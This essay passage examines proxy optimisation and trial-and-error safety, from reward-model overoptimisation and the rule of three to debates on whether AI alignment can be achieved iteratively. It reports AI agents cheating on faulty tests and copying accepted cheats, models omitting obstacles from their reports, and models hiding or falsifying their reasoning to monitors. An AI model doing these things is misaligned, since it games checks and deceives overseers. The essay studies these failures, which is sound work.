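Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully on 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their errors did less damage. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing. Reinforcement learning also made the true score rise and then fall, along a slightly different curve.

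The researchers think random error can't explain the fall, for the same reason it can't in the third column of the baker's table. They mainly blame extremal Goodhart, other researchers' term for when a proxy works for ordinary candidates but fails for extreme ones. If longer answers are usually better in the training examples, a reward model may learn that longer is always better. A wide enough search will then find answers that are far too long.

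People who compare answers sometimes prefer one that only looks right. The experiment leaves out this source of error because it defines the large model's scores as the truth.

### What later work has added

Khalaf and colleagues proved that when a search picks the best of n answers, the average true score can change direction at most once as n grows. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the rise and fall inevitable, but by their theorem it is inevitable only for some scores. If there is only one peak, a searcher who can check the true quality of a sample of answers can find the best n and stop there.

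Such a check requires a second, more reliable judge for at least some candidates. *Whether or Where?* (2026) uses a set of audited answers to test whether the highest scores still go to the most useful answers, and so whether it is safe to compare more candidates. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the scores of atypical answers, because the score is least reliable for them. With this penalty, results kept improving as n grew, while with ordinary selection they rose and then fell. However, the penalty also lowers the scores of really good new ideas, since they are atypical too.

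How far a search can usefully go also depends on how much the score's designers knew. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that the average gain in a simplified model is at most

σ√(2 × the smaller of d² and log(1 + 2pM)),

where σ is the spread in true quality, M the number of comparisons used to train the score, and p the share of all possible answers that suit a particular request. Say p is 1% and M is 100,000. Once the search has compared about 5,400 answers, d² is the larger of the two quantities, and comparing more cannot raise the limit. Ten times as many comparisons would justify about ten times as many answers, but would raise the greatest possible gain by only 14%.

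Aouad and colleagues trained scoring models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used them to choose among up to 8,192 answers. The best true score grew roughly as the theory predicted, even when noise reversed a third of the comparisons. As in the 2022 study, they used a large model in place of people.

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied simulated robots. ("Reward hacking" means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how it is calculated.) At each step, a model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. A checker predicted the result of each sequence and scored it for progress and safety, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring one. The researchers deliberately introduced errors into the checker, such as misjudging where objects were.

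Across 60 tasks, increasing the number of candidates from one to 75 raised the share completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0% with faulty checkers. An accurate checker raised it to 49.8%, so the faulty ones still gave about half the benefit. In some tasks, though, more search made the results much worse. When the robot had to hand over a soda, its success rate fell from 50% with five candidates to 10% with 75. The researchers selected such tasks because they showed the effect, and the soda result is based on ten runs at each setting.

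Their count of unsafe choices is better evidence. On the same set of decisions, a rule that rejected every action the checker predicted to be unsafe still picked an unsafe action 95 times when there were five candidates and 161 times when there were 75. No rule that relies only on the checker's predictions can prevent this, because the checker wrongly predicts that these actions are safe. Choosing somewhat randomly among the high-scoring candidates, which Khalaf and colleagues also recommend, helped modestly.

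### When others copy what passed

In these studies, an undeserved win affects only one choice, but it can do more damage if other searchers see it and build on it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents (language models that can use tools, such as a program for running code). The plans for all 17 experiments were on record before the experiments began.

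Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The agents had instructions not to work around the tests, and to report the problem if they could not finish the task as specified. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it worked around the faulty test to make its code pass. The figures below come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

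| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| The task and a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A record of teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A record with a teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A record with a teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

Vaid suggests that the agent may treat an accepted cheat as permission, or simply as an example of a method that works when every honest attempt has failed. The results support both explanations. The sentence about acceptance increased cheating without showing agents how to cheat, and many agents copied a cheat even after the reviewer had rejected it. In another experiment, cheating fell from 96% to 68% when agents read that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

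Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Every agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, unlabelled. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some of this cheating may not have been copied, because agents in a separate experiment also cheated more after seeing honest teammates fail.

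The bow makers could copy a better bow without knowing why it was better, and an agent can likewise build on a result in the shared record without knowing why it passed the test. The record keeps whatever passed, so the agent inherits cheats as easily as good ideas.

The habit of cheating was less persistent than the copying. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. But the difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

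Results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model tested, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. About four-fifths of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, so the percentages describe that model better than AI agents in general. The tasks were also unusual in that an honest agent could never pass, and cheating may spread more slowly where honest work usually succeeds.

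### The software executive

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth imagines a software executive who is worried about errors. The executive pays developers for changes that reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard and fines them for changes that increase it. The developers learn to make the software fail silently. The dashboard looks better, but customers still have the same problems. Over time the product probably gets worse, because nobody sees what needs fixing.

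Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that training on human approval has the same effect. People judge whether a model's behaviour seems good, and the model is trained on their judgments. This fixes many of the problems they notice. But people consistently overlook some kinds of problem, and training favours behaviour whose faults they overlook. Selection alone can produce this result, even if the model isn't clever and doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Wentworth calls the method "uniquely terrible" because it makes problems harder to see, whereas other methods may only fail to solve them.

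Suppose the software has 100 faults, each of which produces an error message, and for 30 of them silencing the message is easier than repairing the fault. Under the executive's scheme, the other 70 faults are repaired and the 30 messages are silenced, so the dashboard shows no errors while customers still face 30 faults. Customers are better off for now, but the executive has lost the means of finding the remaining faults. Whether the scheme was worthwhile depends on how harmful those faults are and whether anyone else can see them.

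One objection is that the argument must be too strong, because companies reward people for hiding problems all the time and we are still here. Wentworth replies that organisations do hide problems at every level, that the public often finds out only after a disaster, and that humanity has survived because twentieth-century technology made it hard to kill everyone. This answers the objection only for disasters too large to recover from, since Wentworth concedes that people find out about smaller ones and can try again.

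A better reply is that the executive can look beyond the dashboard, to customer complaints or to tests by paid outsiders whose results don't affect anyone's bonus. AI developers can likewise keep some tests out of training. The example also counts against the word "uniquely", because the executive's dashboard is an automatic count that involves no human approval. The danger arises whenever developers train a system on the same signal they use to find its faults.

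Gao and colleagues' results partly support each side. Training on predicted approval improved the true score for a while. They also calculated that collecting fresh judgements and retraining the reward model several times should delay the decline. But fresh judgements won't help if people make the same mistake every time. Wentworth worries about this case, and the experiment didn't test it.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported a problem that resembles the silent failures. The two new models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they behave as intended, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A user who isn't told about the obstacle may believe the job is finished.

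We can't tell the cause from this finding. People may have preferred reports that sounded successful, but other parts of the training could have had the same effect. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. The company also noticed them, though this is easier for a tester who knows about the missing file than for a user who doesn't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, is less reassured by the similar scores on the other tests. He expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve, so a model with the same score may be worse.

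### Persuading Bob and helping Bob

The executive at least knows what good software would be like. Wentworth also quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano on goals that are harder to define. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and see which work. But helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants "can't be done by trial and error", Christiano says. The helper has to understand why a piece of advice would lead to a good decision. Data are still useful, but the helper also has to understand what to learn from them.

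Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between raising reported satisfaction and helping people live well. He expects that for a while people will notice when such measures fail and improve them. But he thinks that as society becomes more complex, improving the measures will itself become too hard for human reasoning and will depend on trial and error, guided by another easy measure.

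An example with 1,000 voters shows what a vote count leaves out. By their own values, half would be better off voting for Alice and half for her rival. Without advice, 70% of each half choose correctly. A persuader gets 100 people in each half to switch from the rival to Alice. A helper instead raises the share who choose correctly to 90% in both halves.

| | Votes for Alice | Voters who choose correctly |
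|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 500 | 700 |
| Persuader | 700 | 700 |
| Helper | 500 | 900 |

A search that counts votes will choose the persuader, even though the helper could well be among the candidates. However many trials the search runs, its test cannot distinguish the helper from no adviser at all. To this extent, Christiano is clearly right.

It is less clear whether a better test would let trial and error find the helper. Parts of the job can be measured. Researchers can check whether Bob knows what Alice has promised. If an adviser makes hundreds of predictions about the effects of policies, researchers can count how many come true, though some will take years. They could also ask voters to list their priorities, randomly assign them different election guides, and see which guide leads more of them to the candidate who fits their list. In the invented example, that test would pick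 the helper. So "can't" is too strong if it means trial and error can never improve advice.

Every such test depends on someone's idea of good advice, and a search can exploit the flaws in that idea. If advisers earn points when Bob is still happy with his vote a year later, an adviser can score well by turning him into a devoted supporter of Alice. The test based on written priorities prevents this, but good advice can fail it. Suppose Bob lists low taxes first, and the adviser tells him that his daughter's school will close without more money. He may change his mind for a good reason, and the advice will still be scored as a failure.

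## Errors that are rare, hidden or cannot be undone

Even a test that measures the real goal can miss a failure that is too rare to have happened yet. For example, a new operation that a surgeon has performed 100 times without a death could still be fairly dangerous.

### What a clean record proves

If each operation carries a chance p of death, independently of the others, the chance of n operations without a death is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a risk of 1%, the surgeon would have a 37% chance of no deaths in 100 operations. With a risk of 3%, the chance is just under 5%. Statisticians commonly use 5% as the cut-off, so if no patient dies in 100 operations, the surgeon can rule out a risk above about 3%, but not one of 1% or 2%.

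In general, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3. This is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to every practising surgeon and credits a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. If none of the 3,000 patients in a drug trial has liver failure, the upper limit on the risk is 0.1%. But if only 150 of them are over eighty, the limit for that age group is 2%.

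The rule uses only the record, although people usually know more. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue for including that knowledge in the calculation. For example, if experience with similar operations counts as another 100 clean cases, the surgeon's upper limit falls from 3% to 1.5%. They also warn that deliberately cautious figures can do harm, because doctors who assume that a new drug is as dangerous as its short record allows may keep prescribing an older one that is worse.

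### Driving 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the same arithmetic to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. The US has about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

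Even cars much safer than human drivers could easily fail this test. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would cause three deaths on average over that distance and have a 5% chance of causing none. That chance would be only 22% for cars twice as safe, and 74% for cars ten times as safe. If the cars caused one death, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars, and safer cars would need even longer because they would cause deaths less often.

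Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American urban areas, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Its record includes at least one fatal crash. According to Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents, a Tesla travelling at about 95 miles per hour hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco in January 2025, including an empty Waymo taxi at a red light, and a man died. Waymo was not to blame, but the death rate for human drivers also includes crashes in which a driver was blameless.

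The rates of more common failures can be measured much sooner. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 instead of 58. Luck can't plausibly explain a difference that large. Critics have asked for more outside evaluations, according to Quartz (2026), and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has since supplied one. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million miles.

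It is reasonable to expect a car that avoids nearly all serious injuries to avoid most deaths too, since the same kinds of crash cause both. Extrapolating to other conditions is riskier, because the taxis drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, in cities with little snow. The software researcher Lorenzo Strigini, quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that this kind of calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Strictly speaking, the count has to start again after a major software update.

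### When one failure ends the search

A taxi company can usually keep operating after a fatal crash, and its engineers can learn from it. Other failures end the search because they leave nobody to learn from them or no means of trying again. If each trial has a 1% chance of such a failure, the chance of surviving 100 trials is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the chance of surviving 1,000 is about 0.004%.

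To have a 95% chance of surviving 100 trials, a searcher has to keep the risk per trial to about 0.05%. By the rule of three, the searcher would have to survive nearly 6,000 trials to show that the risk is that low.

The survivors' own records can be misleading too. Suppose 1,000 travellers each try to cross a frozen lake 100 times, with a 5% chance of drowning on every crossing. About six survive. Each has a perfect record and would calculate from it a risk of at most 3%. Counting the other 994 travellers would correct that estimate, but if a failure kills everyone who might have kept count, only the perfect records remain.

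Averages are also a poor guide when a loss is final. A bet that doubles your money 99 times out of 100 and otherwise loses it all has an excellent average return, but it will ruin almost anyone who keeps staking everything they have. The usual remedies are to risk only part of what you have or to test on something expendable, such as a scale model, which helps only if it fails in the same way as the real thing.

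### Harm that shows late

When a clinical trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. The history of leaded petrol shows why these questions matter.

In the 1920s, American companies began adding a lead compound to petrol because it stopped engines from knocking. John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* uses leaded petrol as an example of a problem that trial and error could not catch. The petrol worked as intended. A test would have had to run for decades on a large scale to reveal the damage, and the public in effect took part in such a test.

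People already knew that lead was poisonous in large doses, and in 1924 five workers died after exposure to the additive at a plant in New Jersey. A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General examined 252 men, including drivers and garage workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer and wider use might be harmful. Even if all 252 men had been healthy, the rule of three would have allowed a risk of up to 1.2%, which could mean harm to a great many people in a country where cars were common.

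The committee was also looking for signs of lead poisoning in grown men, but the most serious effect on the public was probably on children's brains, at doses that caused no obvious symptoms. In 1979 the American psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and his colleagues reported that children with a lot of lead in their baby teeth scored about four points lower on intelligence tests than children with little. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

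### Harm no one thought to look for

In Wentworth's other example, which is imaginary, someone asks a future AI system to design a cheap fusion generator that can be built in a garage. The generator works as promised, and its owner publishes the plans. But the design can easily be turned into a bomb, so before long anyone can build a nuclear weapon at home. The AI system would have said so if asked, but the owner never thought to ask.

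More testing would not have helped the owner, because the tests only covered accidents and the danger lies in what people might do with the plans. If a million generators ran for a year without an accident, the rule of three would put each generator's yearly risk of an accident below three in a million, but the risk of misuse would still be untested.

Wentworth uses a story to argue that we may not be able to rely on an AI system to suggest the missing questions. A medieval lord's enemy is making gunpowder from dung, charcoal and sulphur, which looks to the lord like a harmless ritual. If one AI adviser warns him that the powder will explode and another says the ritual lets people see distant places, he doesn't know enough to tell which is right. He could follow the recipe himself, but then he would be making explosives on the advice of a system he has no reason to trust.

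The lord could sensibly begin by testing a pinch of powder far from the castle. But loose gunpowder burns with a flash and explodes only when confined, so the safe test would produce only a small fire. He would need to know some chemistry to infer from it that a sealed barrel could explode.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a new technology, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, car makers designed engines around leaded petrol, refineries and filling stations were set up to supply it, and governments took decades to remove it.

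Collingridge thought the effects of new technology were too hard to predict for better forecasting to solve the problem. He recommended choosing options that are easy to correct if they turn out badly, keeping alternatives available, and actively looking for errors. For example, a town unsure how much electricity it will need might build several small power stations one at a time, instead of a huge one that takes ten years to finish. The town may pay more for each unit of electricity, but it can stop after the second station if it doesn't need more.

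### Rules for careful trials

Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse asked in *Averting Catastrophe* (1986) why several dangerous technologies had done less damage in the United States than people had feared. They studied toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, damage to the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect. They concluded that regulators had often gone beyond simple trial and error, and described a more careful version with roughly five rules:

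- Take precautions from the start against the worst outcomes that seem plausible.
- While much is still unknown, be more cautious than seems necessary.
- Test for the most serious dangers instead of waiting for experience to reveal them.
- Watch closely for errors, and tighten or relax the precautions as evidence comes in.
- Concentrate on the worst risks, because nobody can study them all.

Early work on genetic engineering followed most of these rules. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause on some experiments that moved genes between species. Two years later the US government issued guidelines that required special laboratories for riskier work and, in many cases, weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the lab. Researchers then tested a bad case by putting the genes of a mouse virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. The genes were far less infectious in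 that form than the virus was. As such evidence accumulated, the government relaxed the guidelines.

These rules supplement Lindblom's small steps, which work best when officials can correct their errors. The initial precautions are meant to keep a failure from becoming a disaster, so that people can learn from it. At Three Mile Island in 1979, part of a reactor core melted, but the containment building kept in nearly all the radioactive material, and engineers learned a lot from the accident.

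But the first rule requires someone to think of the worst outcome beforehand. The biologists knew that an altered microbe might escape and cause disease, but the owner of the fusion generator could have taken every precaution against fire and radiation and still published the plans for a bomb.

### Wildavsky's objection

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that caution also kills people. He criticised the demand for "trial without error", under which nobody may try anything new until it has been proved safe. Much of that proof can come only from trials, so the demand prevents people from discovering safer ways of doing things. Vaccines, for example, harm a few people but protect many more, and a society that had refused to accept any harm from them would still have the diseases they prevent.

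Suppose a new drug would save 1,000 lives a year, and two more years of testing would show whether it has a hidden defect. The delay could lead to as many as 2,000 deaths. If there is a 10% chance of a defect that would kill 5,000 people before doctors noticed, the tests save 500 lives on average, and the delay does more harm than good. If the defect would kill 100,000 people, the tests save 10,000 lives on average, and the delay is justified.

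Wildavsky preferred resilience, his term for a general ability to recover from surprises, over preparing in advance for each possible danger. Money, knowledge and spare capacity are useful in almost any emergency, but a precaution against one hazard is wasted if a different one occurs. He accepted that preparing for a specific danger is better when people know what it is and how likely it is.

Driverless cars support his argument. RAND researchers used the model documented in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) to compare allowing such cars once they are slightly safer than human drivers with waiting until they are nearly perfect. In many of the scenarios they considered, waiting led to hundreds of thousands more deaths over the following decades. Allowing the cars earlier, while they still have some faults, also gives developers more miles to learn from,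 so they can improve the cars sooner.

Each crash harms a limited number of people, and the rest of society survives to learn from it. Wildavsky's argument depends on this. We can weigh deaths from a faulty drug against deaths from delaying a drug because both are limited, but resilience doesn't help if a failure leaves nobody alive to recover.

### AI and the first critical attempt

People disagree about whether advanced AI could cause such a failure. Those who accept the possibility also disagree about whether developers can make AI safe by trial and error. The aim, called alignment, is to build AI systems that do what people intend.

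Wentworth argues that humanity will probably survive if developers can see what is wrong with their AI systems and fix it. A catastrophe is therefore most likely where that process fails, and he thinks people who want to prevent one should concentrate on those cases. The process might fail because of incentives to hide errors, because a sudden jump in ability leaves no time for corrections, or because a system behaves well only because it is being tested.

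Suppose there is a 70% chance that trial and error works for AI, with a 2% risk of catastrophe if it does and 40% if it doesn't. The total risk is then 13.4%, and about nine-tenths of it comes from cases where trial and error fails, even though it is more likely to work. That share doesn't show that the total risk is large. It also doesn't settle where effort is best spent, because researchers might reduce the 2% much more easily than the 40%, although companies have their own reasons to fix problems they can see.

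The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that once an AI system is powerful enough to kill everyone, a serious mistake in its design cannot be corrected, so the first attempt at running such a system safely has to succeed. He believes that alignment is possible in principle, and that people might manage it within a century if they had unlimited retries. Developers can experiment on weaker systems, but he expects many of the worst problems to appear only in stronger ones. For example, a system may begin to deceive its developers only when it is clever enough to succeed, and it could then hide later problems from them.

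Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepts that the first critical attempt has to succeed but argues that researchers can learn beforehand, for example by building small models of alignment failures, trying to understand what happens inside AI systems, and studying deception. In his view, if they can't solve deception, it alone would be fatal, so the other hidden problems hardly matter. Solving it would let them see those problems and work on them. He also expects developers to keep training their systems as they gradually become more intelligent, so that no single step takes the systems far beyond what developers have tested.

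Christiano worries more about institutions. Engineers usually have to solve a safety problem because the product fails until they do. But a company can probably build and sell valuable AI systems without solving alignment, so nothing forces it to finish that work before the systems become dangerous. He also expects little time to pass between weak AI systems and very strong ones, and a series of small steps helps only if people have time to examine the result of each one.

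### Could careful iteration succeed?

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, Harms (2025) imagines how iteration might go under unusually good conditions. Yunna is an AI system that runs as thousands of cooperating copies, each about as capable as a very clever person. Its developers have trained it to be corrigible, which means letting people correct it or shut it down, but the training data contain mistakes. A wise and careful man is in charge. Researchers read Yunna's reasoning, probe its inner workings and set traps to see whether it misbehaves when it believes nobody is watching.

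Harms groups Wentworth's reasons for failure into three dangers. He puts the chance of disaster at 25% for a sudden jump in ability, 50% for deception and hidden problems, and 70% for confusion about what corrigibility means. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is

0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 11%.

Harms emphasises that this is a rough guess. It also assumes that the three disasters are independent. The chance of avoiding all three could be as high as 30% if the same circumstances tend to produce them, or zero if they tend to occur in different circumstances. The scenario also leaves out political pressure and competition between companies, so the chance in practice would presumably be lower. Harms thinks that trying to build a superintelligence this way would be reckless and would probably fail. He disagrees with Wentworth only about whether we can be sure of that.

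Harms compares the problem to testing whether a student knows algebra. A student who solves one equation may have copied the answer or memorised a trick. But the teacher can set harder problems, leave the room and ask for an explanation, and each success is further evidence that the student understands. Harms admits that motives are harder to test than abilities, especially when the one being tested knows about the test, but he thinks the tests still provide some evidence.

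Wentworth replies that they may provide none. Developers can reward Yunna for reporting that it has searched its own mind for bad intentions, but they reward the report whether or not it did the search, and faking the search may be easier than doing it. More generally, he says, people who measure one thing as a stand-in for another usually misunderstand how the two are related. When they do, he thinks they are as likely to change their minds in the wrong direction as in the right one, and would do better to ignore the measurement.

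### How far safe tests carry over

All of them accept that developers can test weaker systems, or strong ones under close guard. They disagree about how much a good result reveals about a powerful system that is free to act. For example, suppose the developers initially think there is a 50% chance that a system is safe, and it then passes either one test or ten independent tests.

| Chance that a safe system passes each test | Chance that an unsafe system passes each test | Belief that it is safe after one pass | After ten passes |
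|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 83% | almost 100% |
| 100% | 90% | 53% | 74% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 99% | 48% | 28% |

The first two rows fit Harms's view of the algebra tests. Even a fairly weak test is informative if developers can repeat it in different ways. In the third row, an unsafe system always recognises the test and behaves well, so even many passes are no evidence of safety. In the last row, Wentworth's worst case, a deceptive system passes more often than an honest one, which sometimes admits a mistake and fails. A perfect record should therefore make the developers more suspicious.

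Researchers can use Christiano's approach to find out which row applies. They train a model to hide a bad intention, then count how often their tests expose it. This gives a detection rate for models like the one they trained. Yudkowsky would object that the rate will change as systems become more intelligent, and that nobody can safely measure it for a system that could kill everyone.

For driverless cars, we can estimate deaths from injuries because decades of crashes by human drivers show how the two are related. AI has no such record, because a catastrophe of the kind Yudkowsky fears has never happened. Reasonable people can therefore disagree about the risk, but a long series of successful tests is weaker evidence of safety for AI than it would be for a car.

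### Doubts inside the laboratories

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees, they said, no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

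The sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. This supports both sides of the dispute. Researchers noticed the behaviour before a catastrophe, as Christiano expected they could. But a model that misleads its monitors is more likely to pass their tests when it is unsafe, which is closer to the situation in the third row of the table. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

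The sources are anonymous, and "many employees" could mean a small minority. But neither company's spokesperson disputed the account in the replies Mills quotes. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

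Staff at both companies have also debated keeping the strongest models for internal use. This would limit how many people could misuse them, but Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Mills reports that unreleased models had already caused serious incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Using such a model internally is still a trial, and its failure may harm people outside the company.

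## Whether understanding can replace trials

When a trial is too slow or too dangerous to run, the alternative is to reason out the result beforehand. Inventors have long disagreed about how much work this saves. The best-known case is Thomas Edison's.

### Edison's haystack

The day after Edison died in 1931, the *New York Times* published the recollections of Nikola Tesla, who had come to America in 1884 to work for him on motors and generators. Tesla admired Edison's energy but called his method "inefficient in the extreme". He said Edison would look for a needle in a haystack by examining one straw after another, without considering where the needle was likely to be. According to Tesla Universe's *Tesla Says Edison Was an Empiricist*, Tesla believed that "just a little theory and calculation" would have saved 90% of the labour.

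Edison's search for a lamp filament, the thin strip that glows when a current heats it, seems to fit this description. Works in Progress' *Thomas Edison, tinkerer* (2023) describes how he and an assistant took every fibrous material they could find and baked it into carbon, including ginger root, pomegranate peel and jute boiled in maple syrup. Edison rejected more than 6,000 specimens. When bamboo looked promising, he sent explorers around the world to find the best kind.

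His laboratory records, described in Invention & Technology's *New Light on Edison's Light*, give a more mixed picture. In the autumn of 1878 Edison built dozens of platinum lamps with devices to stop the metal from melting, without studying much of the earlier work, and none was any good. Tesla's criticism fits those months well. Edison then hired a physicist, Francis Upton, and the team read old patents and analysed rival systems. They noticed that these systems needed very large currents, and therefore a lot of expensive copper.

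Edison could work out a remedy with simple arithmetic. Power is voltage multiplied by current, and resistance is voltage divided by current. A 100-watt lamp can run on 10 amps at 10 volts, with a resistance of 1 ohm, or on 1 amp at 100 volts, with a resistance of 100 ohms. In the same wire, the smaller current wastes only a hundredth as much energy. Edison therefore knew he needed a high-resistance filament, months before he had one that lasted, and he could rule out low-resistance lamps without building them. In October 1879 his team tested a few inches of carbonised cotton thread in a good vacuum. It had a resistance of 100 ohms and glowed steadily.

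In response to Tesla's criticism, historians who have studied Edison's notebooks argue that Edison generally used trial and error where theory was lacking. For his telephone transmitter, he tried hundreds of substances before choosing lampblack, a kind of soot. Michael Gorman and Bernard Carlson point out that no chemical theory at the time could have identified the right form of carbon.

Edison's staff also read before they experimented. According to the Edison Papers, a research project at Rutgers University, Wilson Howell spent two weeks in the laboratory's library studying insulation for underground cables. He left with a list of materials and boiled mixtures of them in small kettles. Many failed, but the partial successes suggested what to try next.

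Tesla's figure is hard to check, because he didn't say which theory would have helped, and he arrived years after the search for a filament. Even if theory had ruled out 90% of the specimens, Edison would still have had about 600 to test.

### Strategies without practice

The AI alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis argued in 2023 that people overrate practice. He described a rule of thumb, such as "take the centre square first" in noughts and crosses, as a record that a certain action tends to achieve a certain goal in a certain environment. He reasoned that anyone who knows the goal and how the environment works can derive the rule, so a list of past attempts adds no information.

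Someone who had forgotten how to play noughts and crosses could work out from the rules, without playing a game, that the centre is a good first move. It lies on four of the eight winning lines, while a corner lies on three and the middle of a side on two.

Ruthenis concludes that researchers could in principle work out how to align a powerful AI system before anyone builds one, and that such a system might succeed at unfamiliar tasks on its first attempt. He adds that people have had some success in fields where they can't learn from their own failures because failure kills them. In many of those fields, though, people learned from the deaths of others.

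Critics replied that nature's rules aren't given in advance. People usually learn how an environment works by trying things, as Edison learned how platinum behaves at white heat. Even mathematicians, who know their axioms, try examples to judge which results are likely to hold.

Ruthenis accepts that practice is often the most efficient way to learn, but argues that the experiments people learn from need not be attempts at the task itself. In his view, engineers could learn enough from small-scale tests, and from experiments unrelated to rockets, to build a rocket that works the first time. They build prototypes because learning without them usually costs far more. One critic noted that Ruthenis had given no example of a major invention made without practice.

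Computing a strategy can also take more effort than trying things out. The hidden clock raised a similar problem, since a searcher could have enough information but no practical way to use it. Ruthenis himself notes that conscious reasoning is too slow to control your muscles in a fight. The rules of chess determine which first moves are best, but nobody has worked out which they are, because there are more than 10⁴⁰ possible positions. AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind announced in 2017, was given the rules and still learned to play well through tens of millions of games against itself.

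Ruthenis is right that practice adds nothing to a complete description of the environment, but that doesn't mean anyone has such a description or the resources to compute a strategy from it. The description normally comes from trials, as his critics argue, but they haven't shown that these must be attempts at the dangerous task. Safer experiments are enough if they reveal what matters at full scale, which the medieval lord would not have learned from testing a pinch of loose gunpowder.

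### Trials in the head

AlphaZero's practice games used only computing time. Popper and Campbell thought that human thinking works in much the same way. In their view, our theories "die in our stead", as Popper put it, because we imagine an action, predict the result and drop the idea if the result is bad.

The German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler studied chimpanzees on Tenerife from 1913 to 1920, and they seemed to solve problems without trial and error. When a banana was out of reach, a chimpanzee would often pause, then fetch a stick or stack boxes in one smooth sequence. Köhler called this insight. Bertrand Russell joked that animals studied by Americans rushed about until they found the answer by chance, while those studied by Germans sat still and thought.

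Cziko replies, in *The Development and Functioning of Thought*, a chapter of *Without Miracles*, that the word "insight" doesn't explain where the idea came from. Köhler wondered about this too. In a geometry puzzle he used, the solver has to find the length of one diagonal of a rectangle drawn inside a circle. The answer is obvious once the solver draws the other diagonal, because that diagonal is a radius of the circle, but this doesn't explain why anyone would draw it before knowing that it will help. Cziko suggests that the brain produces different ways of seeing the figure until one works. If so, the chimpanzee may have spent its pause mentally trying many ideas that failed.

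A sudden solution after a pause doesn't show whether this is what happened. Gabora (2013), using Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* as an example, also objects that successive ideas are not separate blind trials, because each sketch an artist makes changes the standards for judging the next. This counts against a close parallel with natural selection, but an artist can still try out an idea and reject it.

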